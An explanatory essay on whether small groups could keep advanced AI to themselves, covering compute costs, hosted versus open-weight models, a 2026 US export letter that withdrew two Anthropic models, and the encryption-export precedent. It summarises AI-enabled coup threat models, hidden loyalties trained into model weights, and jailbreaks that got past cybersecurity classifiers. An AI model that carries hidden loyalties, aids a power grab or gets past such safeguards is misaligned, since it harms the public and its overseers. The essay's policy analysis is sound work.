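# Could powerful elites keep advanced AI to themselves? Access limits, information control and the seizure of computers

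## The claim, and what it means to keep AI to oneself

A small group has exclusive access to AI when it can use an AI capability that others can neither use nor match. Writers on AI policy mainly discuss the danger that such a group might use a very capable system to take power over everyone else. One reply is that no group could keep such a system to itself for long, because capable computers are in homes and offices all over the world and much of the research behind AI is public. On this view, a small group could shut others out only by controlling information or by getting a state or an army to seize private computers. How far this reply is right depends on what an AI system physically is and on what counts as keeping it to oneself.

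### What a frontier model consists of

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023. A model consists of a large file of numbers, called its weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines them arithmetically with the weights, and turns the result back into text.

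A developer needs compute, data and know-how to produce the weights. Compute is computing power, measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Data is the text, code and other material from which the model learns. Know-how covers the algorithms and a lot of practical skill, such as keeping thousands of chips working on one job. The algorithms are the easiest part to pass on. Jeremy Howard (2023) remarked in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the basic ideas behind the models of the time fit in a few lines of code.

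Training produces the weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been a little better, then repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Inference is running the finished model. By a standard rule of thumb for the simplest designs, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two FLOP per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens with that model takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training takes 30 billion times as much computation as writing the answer.

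Cost alone shuts most people out of training. Howard put the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might seize a state, cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Once a model is trained, though, copying the file of weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. It therefore matters whether a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, or offers a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the owner keeps the weights. But the largest models need data-centre chips, and consumer hardware (the computers, graphics cards and phones that private people buy) may not have the memory to hold them.

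### Who would do the excluding

The elites in this debate are a narrower group than the rich or the well connected. Forethought, a research institute, has in mind the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These people start from very different positions. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson said that an AI company has exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in the development process to get it. The company's leaders already hold the weights and can exclude the public just by not releasing them. A president who wants to exclude the company as well needs some power over it, such as a contract, an order or, as a last resort, soldiers.

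### The argument in steps

The case that such people could not keep AI to themselves goes roughly like this:

1. Computers capable of running advanced AI are in many private hands.
2. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI spreads.
3. A small group can therefore exclude others only by controlling information or by seizure, meaning that the state takes computers or data centres from their owners, by legal order or by force.
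4. Both are costly and visible.
5. Lasting exclusion is therefore unlikely.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which computers count. Howard pointed out that the graphics processors used to train models are the same hardware that people use for games, and claimed in 2023 that gaming still had more of that capacity than AI did. Volunteers could pool it over the internet, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. But Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, says that the hobbyists of the 1970s could put their hopes in computers that were getting smaller and cheaper, while AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that large-scale compute is scarce and dominated by a few cloud firms and chip companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC).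 If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, which defends a ban on owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s (a type of data-centre chip), puts the price of nine at $270,000 or more, or about $30,000 each. A small firm could afford that, but most households could not. The same page adds that AI will not need enormous computing power forever, which would make the premise truer over time. The direct test of the premise is what consumer hardware can do with a current model.

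Knowledge spreads through publication, staff changing jobs, leaks, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Secrecy and publication bans hinder all of these. It is hard to deny outright that knowledge spreads, so the useful quantity is how long it takes. Researchers have tried to measure this lag between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a model that others can run. Even if the lag is short, others still need the hardware. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published by From the New World, treats hardware as easy to restrict, whatever happens to the software.

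The third premise looks weakest as stated, because it offers only two options and there seem to be more. A company can refuse access to a hosted model. A government can pressure the company without seizing any computers, as the US government did in June 2026 when it had two leading models withdrawn by letter. A government can also regulate chips before anyone buys them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this would be easier than regulating the factories that make Xanax, since there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them, and that the rules could mostly leave phones and laptops alone, because AI chips are very different from consumer hardware.

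A defender of the argument could answer that a company's refusal to hand over its weights is itself a form of information control. That answer supports the third premise but weakens the fourth, that exclusion is costly and visible. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers pays for little beyond security, and outsiders may notice nothing. Forethought observed in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally, and that they were already using models this way for months before release. The fourth premise is more plausible for two cruder methods, the seizure of computers and information warfare, which is the organised use of secrecy, censorship, deception and persuasion to control what an opponent or a public knows and does.

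### Alone, first, or more

People who argue about whether an elite could "keep AI to itself" tend to treat three different advantages as one. A group may have a capability that others continue to lack (sole possession). It may have the capability earlier than others, who then catch up (a lead). Or everyone may have the capability, but the group has far more of it (scale).

Suppose that in January a company finishes a model that can search a computer program for security flaws as well as an expert can, and that each running copy gets through one program a day. The company has 100,000 chips and each chip runs ten copies, so it searches a million programs a day. If nobody else ever builds or obtains such a model, the company has sole possession. Now suppose that in July someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. The company's lead was about 180 days, long enough to search 180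 million programs before anyone else had searched one. From July on, a small firm with eight of the same chips can run 80 copies. They are as skilled as the company's copies, but the company has 12,500 times as many, so the small firm would need about 34 years to search as many programs as the company searches in a day.

The small firm may not mind, because if it has eighty programs to protect, it also finishes in a day. Modest access is very useful to people who want to manage their own affairs, but much less useful to people who have to match a large opponent everywhere at once.

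Scattered hardware and spreading knowledge make it hard for any one group to be the only one with advanced AI. They also limit how far ahead a group can get, but they don't eliminate its lead, and they do almost nothing to reduce an advantage in scale, because someone who copies the weights doesn't get the data centre. Forethought estimates that if AI systems by 2030 did human-level work with as little computation as a human brain, a single project could run one to ten billion copies. Each would work about five times a person's hours, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. That is a big assumption, and the report's text gives only a looser figure of "millions or billions" of copies. But even with a thousandth as many copies, the project would be far ahead of someone with a few graphics cards.

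Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, a delay of months could create an enormous gap in capability, because the leader's models would be improving the next models in the meantime. The leader could then use that advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for restrictions on them. A temporary lead might therefore become close to sole possession without anyone seizing computers from private homes.

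### Why people fear exclusive access

Forethought worries about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion and strategic planning. In April 2025 it judged that such AI was far beyond the systems of the day but plausible within five to ten years. If everyone had these abilities, different actors could still keep each other in check. The danger comes from unequal access to them, which Forethought expects both between AI projects and within them.

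Among AI projects, rising costs push out smaller developers. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one for security reasons. Forethought thinks such a merger could give the resulting project a lead of many years.

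Within a project, access can narrow to a handful of people. Today many employees use versions of a model with few safety restrictions, partly because they need them for their work. If AI systems take over the research, employees will no longer have that need. Security rules will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary staff, but a chief executive can demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a head of state by citing national security. Those few might also conceal how good their systems had become, so the public could believe it was a few months behind when it was much further behind.

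The report describes several ways from such a position to a coup. The group could have its AI design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. It could hack the autonomous weapons that the army already has. Or it could have many AI strategists work around the clock on older methods of taking power, by winning elections, finding legal loopholes and removing checks one at a time. The group would not have to overpower the whole army. Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* an account of military coups in which the plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. On this account, a minority can succeed if it controls what people believe for long enough. This matters for the word "lasting" in the argument's conclusion, because a group that needs its advantage only until it has taken power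 can manage with a temporary lead.

Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup. The most obvious use for it would be to get advice on how to fill the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. A leader who skipped that step would have to rely on what Davidson called the more sci-fi-esque claims about superintelligent AI, such as a small set of factories producing drones good enough to defeat the state. He worries more about a president who openly procures military robots that obey only the president, which requires no better AI than anyone else has. Wide access to AI would prevent a coup that depends on exclusive access, but it would not prevent this one, because the opposition could not load its equally good models onto the army's machines.

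To prevent exclusive access, Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties, though not always with the public. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, and AI research capabilities to employees and auditors, so that no one can hide a loyalty in a model without others being able to find it. Military capabilities should not be shared widely, and several government bodies should oversee them. Forethought also advises against merging AI projects unless other risks make it necessary, though it grants that a single project might ease the race between developers and better protect model weights from theft.

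### Why people fear the attempt to restrict

Jeremy Howard, of the AI research group fast.ai, has a similar fear of concentrated power and blames the restrictions for it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that its greatest risks come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, in July 2023, Howard published an essay criticising a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models and perhaps licences as well.

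He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service built on top of it. People inside the licensed companies still have the full model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study and alter its weights, and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could. Each new model then widens the gap, and a licensing board decides who gets full access.

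Howard also says that the restrictions will fail, since weights are easy to copy and thieves can use blackmail and bribery to get them. This is compatible with his warning about a dangerous elite, because his "haves" include big companies, governments, organised crime and anyone with access to a stolen copy. In his picture, the restrictions still exclude the law-abiding. A capability could therefore leak to hundreds of organisations and still be out of reach for nearly everybody.

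He goes further on enforcement, arguing that enforcing limits on training would require global surveillance of all computers and the bombing of unauthorised data centres, because people could otherwise pool their personal machines to train a large model. He and Astral Codex Ten disagree on this point. If frontier models can be trained only on special chips from a few factories, a government can control training while ignoring laptops, but not if pooled gaming machines are enough.

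Howard would rather regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and leave development open, because he thinks most people would use powerful models to create and to protect. His main precedent is open-source software, which runs much of the internet. It's a good precedent for finding and fixing flaws in code, where one repair can serve everyone, but a weaker one for a capability that could let a single attacker do more damage than many defenders could prevent. Forethought would keep military capabilities from the public for that kind of reason. Howard would presumably reply that Forethought's trusted parties are just a larger circle of haves. The researcher at Windows on Theory is closer to Howard, and rejects the idea that only the government and a few labs should have advanced AI. The researcher accepts that the risks are real, as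 Soviet spies were in the McCarthy years, but argues that the loss of freedom in those years was still not worth it.

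## Restricting access to models by company policy and by law

A company that hosts a model can shut people out of it without touching their computers, because every request has to pass through the company's servers. It can keep the model unreleased, open accounts only for customers it has picked, or turn away whole countries, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does with China. It can also let nearly everyone in but block certain kinds of request. A government can get the company to impose any of these restrictions.

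### What companies hold back on their own

A developer can keep a model in-house, and as Forethought noted, outsiders may then not learn what it can do. Release to selected partners is easier to observe. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations chosen by Anthropic in Project Glasswing, a programme whose partners (Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them) use Anthropic's models for defensive cybersecurity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it restricted Mythos 5 because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so attackers would want it too. This is a company's estimate of its own product, though US officials seem to have agreed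 with it.

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mainly in the safeguards between the user and the model. Classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect signs of harmful use) check each request to Fable 5 and the model's output, and block either if it looks like a dangerous cybersecurity task. Anthropic blocks plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities, which defenders do every day. It also blocks some requests that are probably innocent, and for Fable 5 it blocks a much wider range of these than for any earlier model. Many users complained. The public got most of the model's abilities, but not its help with these cybersecurity tasks or with some ordinary programming that resembled them.

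Users can try to get around this kind of exclusion by jailbreaking the model, which means finding a prompt that gets past the safeguards. They couldn't do this if the model were withheld from them entirely. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5 until Anthropic noticed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attacks and stop them, which is a real drawback for customers who would rather not leave their data with a supplier.

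In September 2026, OpenAI similarly restricted access to some functions within a single model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber functions.

Project Glasswing looks much like what Forethought advised about who should get cyber capabilities first. But Forethought wanted those parties to be independent, and the Glasswing partners are not very independent, because they have permission to use the model but don't have its weights, so they depend on the developer for every request. In June 2026 they lost that permission in one evening, although neither they nor Anthropic had decided to end it.

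### Two models withdrawn by letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times of its plans for 9 June and had heard no objection.

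On the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the model had written code showing how to exploit one of them. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

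Officials and people close to Anthropic give different accounts of Friday's events. Officials say they spent hours trying to get the company to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports this alongside the company's version. People close to Anthropic say that the government telephoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. Amodei argued on later calls that the bypass was narrow. In both accounts, the government made a request before it issued an order. The accounts differ on whether it told Anthropic enough to judge that request, and outsiders have no other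 evidence to settle the question.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. He required a licence before any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' products, so the developer may know which company sent a request but not who typed it. Anthropic therefore had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of excluding every foreigner. It described this as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

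Some people could still lawfully use the models. As Anthropic described the order, it did not apply to US citizens inside the company, and it presumably did not apply to the government's own testers either. These people therefore had nearly exclusive access for two weeks, which the government had brought about with one letter in less than five hours. Nobody had set out to create this exclusive access, and nothing suggests that anyone used it to gain power.

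On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not change the rules for Fable 5. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, many of them Fortune 500 companies, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That order makes sense if officials were worried about who would use the model rather than what it could do, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the public.

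The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also made formally voluntary promises to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

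Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations that the government had approved, and said it was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, at home and abroad. In the second half of July, after the licence requirement had ended, a legal overview on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions. The release was again restricted by company policy, as it had been on 9 June, but the government now had a say in who got access.

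### Whether the order was justified

Officials said little in public about their reasons. Anthropic says Lutnick gave no specifics of the security concern in his first letter. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that the department had acted on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When committee members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department.

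Anthropic's main objection was that the report showed nothing special. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic added that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, no developer could release a new model. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set by statute, with clear and transparent rules.

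Anthropic has an obvious interest here, but its claim names the models, so others can check it. The government published nothing comparable. The test shows only that this report revealed no dangerous ability unique to Fable 5, and the next report might still reveal one. An official who believed that Fable 5 contained Mythos 5 behind imperfect safeguards might reasonably worry about those safeguards even if the first person to probe them got only a little way past them.

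Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two views of when a government should control a model. On the first, it should do so only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, because otherwise control achieves little. On the second, it should act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if other products on the market have it too, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Anthropic argued from the first view. The government's position is less clear. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no such threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. This sounds like the first view applied to the model as a whole, but the evidence that prompted the order concerned abilities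 that weaker models also had.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including unrestricted open-weight ones, also had the capability of concern, and whether the department had measured every model against the same standard. They also asked what would get the order lifted and who would decide.

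### Is using a hosted model an export?

The legal dispute is about what crosses the border. Export law first covered goods and later expanded to software and technical data. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", which is how an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. In each of these cases, someone receives the controlled item. But when a person in Toronto uses a hosted model, they send text to a data centre and get text back, while the model's weights stay in the data centre.

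In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown explain the two grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department inform a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries of concern such as China and Russia. Officials call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

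The lawyers find several things new in this. Commerce had written rules for model weights before, but had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and the lawyers read the bill as a sign that the department lacked that power. The bill is some evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

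The lawyers grant that the worry about foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given what Mythos reportedly can do, but they know of no precedent for extending it to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Congress and the courts act more slowly than a department that can impose controls by letter. The four members had asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee that the department had carried out no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the administration since February, when the president directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and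 a judge took about four weeks to block parts of that action. The June controls lasted only eighteen days. A government could therefore probably keep a hosted model from the public for some weeks on doubtful legal grounds before a court intervened.

### Approval without a letter

On 26 June, the same day as the partial exemption, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by one named Sol, and said it was holding back the full launch at the government's request. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, puts the number of vetted partners at about 20. According to a report in The Information, cited by Kundu (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Mondaq reports that the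 government was approving certain customers, while Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that it was approving every one.

The request reportedly arose from concerns at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to find the threats before hostile governments and criminals had the model, and were particularly worried about attacks on infrastructure. Kundu could find no published criteria for choosing customers. OpenAI complied. According to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, the company called the limited release the best route to a wide one within weeks, but warned that this degree of government oversight should not become permanent, because it kept the tools from developers, businesses, security workers and partners abroad. By 8 July the Commerce Department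 had cleared the model for general release.

OpenAI described all this as a request, and compliance with the executive order is voluntary. But two weeks earlier, every developer had watched Anthropic lose its newest product within a day. Kessler made the connection in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the order. One person familiar with the events had already described the arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Once a government has sent one such letter, it may not have to send many more, which makes the second exclusion easier than the first. The second is also less visible, because a delayed launch looks like an ordinary business decision unless someone announces the reason.

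Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about what their models can do. His point about incentives seems right, since Anthropic had told officials about its launch in advance and that did not protect it. If developers react that way, they will keep more capabilities in-house, where even the government may not know about them.

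Cutting off access also harms the reputation of American models abroad. Over lunch at the G7 summit, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Politicians in France and Britain drew the same lesson, and a British MP said that hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Customers who lose a model overnight have a good reason to want one that nobody can switch off, but the order can explain only a little of that fall because it came near the end of the period. Dawn gives rising prices as another reason customers were moving to open models.

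### Models that nobody can recall

People can run an open-weight model without an account or a connection to the developer. In mid-June, while Fable 5 was switched off, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and redistribute it with almost no conditions. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was still some months behind the best hosted models.

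A government that decided such a model was too dangerous could still do a good deal. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but that export controls can work at certain chokepoints. The earliest is publication itself. A government can forbid a developer in its own country to release the next model, and if it acts before the upload, it prevents every later copy.

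After a model's weights are published, a government can still restrict access through intermediaries. Most people who download open weights get them from a few large sites, and many others rent the use of the model from a cloud firm. A government could order the sites to remove the file and the cloud firms to stop running the model. The model would then be harder to find, and most people without strong hardware would lose access to it.

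Business use is even easier to restrict. A bank or a defence contractor has auditors, lawyers and a lot to lose, so a ban on a particular model would probably work there without much policing. According to Mondaq's overview, companies with duties under US export law can already break that law by how they use a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or Kimi.

None of these measures reaches the copies already on people's disks. Those copies work as well after a ban as before, and their owners can pass them on, so a model may also circulate in altered form under another name. Mondaq reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main download site, build on them. An inspector who searched for the original file would miss the altered versions. A ban would therefore work best on companies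 with a compliance department, less well on private hobbyists, and hardly at all on criminals or a foreign army. Howard objects to restrictions for this reason, and he seems to be right about models already published.

Somewhat oddly, the existing US export rule on model weights covers those that companies already guard for their own reasons and leaves out those that anybody may download. The Biden administration issued this AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. It also covered weights that foreigners had trained abroad, if they had used facilities built around American AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but never removed the text. The Commerce Department planned to replace it by the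 end of September 2026 with a rule that would take effect before the public could comment. As long as the old text stands, the department could start enforcing it again without notice.

People disagree about whether governments should go further and restrict open models selectively, by capability or by country of origin. Hoefer's two ideas lead to different policies here. A government that considers only whether a model adds to what attackers already have would leave most open models alone, since they lag behind the frontier, and would loosen restrictions on a hosted model once an open one matched it. A government that acts on capability itself would have to stop open releases before they reached the level of Mythos 5, because it couldn't do anything useful once such a model was released.

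The case for singling out Chinese models is partly about trust. A developer can train a hidden flaw or loyalty into a model's weights, and running the model on someone else's hardware doesn't remove it. Haitham Mengad, a music start-up founder quoted in Dawn, sees no risk in Chinese models and calls the fears emotional. He is right that the developer can't see the user's data when the model runs on someone else's hardware. But the risk of a hidden flaw or loyalty remains, and it would justify a ban in sensitive offices. It gives much less support to a ban for everyone, and neither ban would take the capability away from China.

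Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the Chinese government to lose its enthusiasm for open models too. He told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos are dangerous, China will not want them to be open either. If he is right, the US and Chinese governments could together stop nearly all new open releases near the frontier. According to Mondaq's overview, the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier development and, by one count, account for all 50 top-ranked models. Mistral, in France, is the only company elsewhere that people regularly describe as close to the frontier. But each government would have to trust the other to keep blocking open releases, and Chinese developers are winning customers partly because the US government can't switch their models off.

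### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop people from spreading code. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon had users abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text programmers write, as a printed book, and books could be exported freely. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages to rebuild a later version.

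In 1995 Daniel Bernstein sued over the licence rule itself. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licence scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it forced people to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one, but the court then withdrew that ruling and decided to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people put encryption source code online if they notified the government, so the dispute ended mostly because the government gave way. Hoefer thinks the encryption fights settled that a government can control intangible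 code. That is true of software that a company sells privately, but Bernstein's case suggests otherwise for code that its author wants to publish, even though the appeal ruling no longer counts as precedent.

Meanwhile American companies sold weakened products abroad. The export versions of web browsers used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, while the domestic versions used 128-bit keys. The arrangement resembles Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a weaker product for the general public and a stronger one for people the authorities trust. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in about eight days by trying keys on borrowed computers. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that attackers could use this against people who had never bought an export product.

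The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption but did not prevent it. Controls on AI models need not fail the same way, because frontier models cost far more to build and run than encryption software. One person with a home computer could write PGP, and because the mathematics was in journals, a competent programmer could have rewritten it in months if every copy had vanished. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government can easily contact all of those in its territory. PGP also ran on any personal computer, while the largest models need hardware that few people own.

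Legal protection is probably weaker for weights than for source code, too. The judges who sided with Bernstein relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. People don't use weights that way. Printed at four characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example would fill 80 million pages, and a reader would learn nothing from them. A developer could still argue that publishing weights is part of scientific communication, and a court might accept that, but Bernstein's victory doesn't settle the question. His case has even less bearing on hosted models like Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not published and did not want to publish.

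Like the 1990s limits on exporting encryption, an American ban on publishing model weights would not bind foreign competitors. American encryption companies complained then that foreign companies were selling products they themselves could not export, and the US government has no authority over Z.ai or Moonshot AI today. The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American developers already keep theirs on their own servers, so the ban would mostly forbid American companies from doing something they don't do now.

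## How withheld capabilities reach others, and how fast

A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can still lose exclusive access to that model's capabilities. Others may build an equally good model, train one on the model's answers, steal the weights, or download a model that a competitor gives away. Most of these routes bring the capabilities to another large developer first, and the public gets them later or not at all.

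### Rivals who get there on their own

Rivals can also develop a withheld capability themselves, without a leak. They need chips, money, data and skilled researchers, and knowing that an idea has already worked for someone else saves them a lot of effort. The leading developers have all of this and catch up with each other quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on that index from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. Google took it again on 18 November and kept it for 23 days. Nobody trains a frontier model from scratch in three weeks, so OpenAI must have been well advanced with its own model each time. A developer with an equally capable rival may therefore have a new capability to itself for only a few weeks.

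Developers with fewer chips have usually taken longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. The next big step was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight reasoning model, four months later. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. But everyone could see that the approach worked, which probably helped researchers a lot in choosing what to try next.

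The main obstacle to rediscovering a withheld capability is a shortage of chips and money. Secrecy is also an obstacle if rivals don't know there is something to look for.

### Papers, rumours and departing staff

Other developers can learn a method from published research. DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained R1, so later developers could start from its method. A company can prevent this by not publishing, and the leading American developers now disclose little about how they train their best models.

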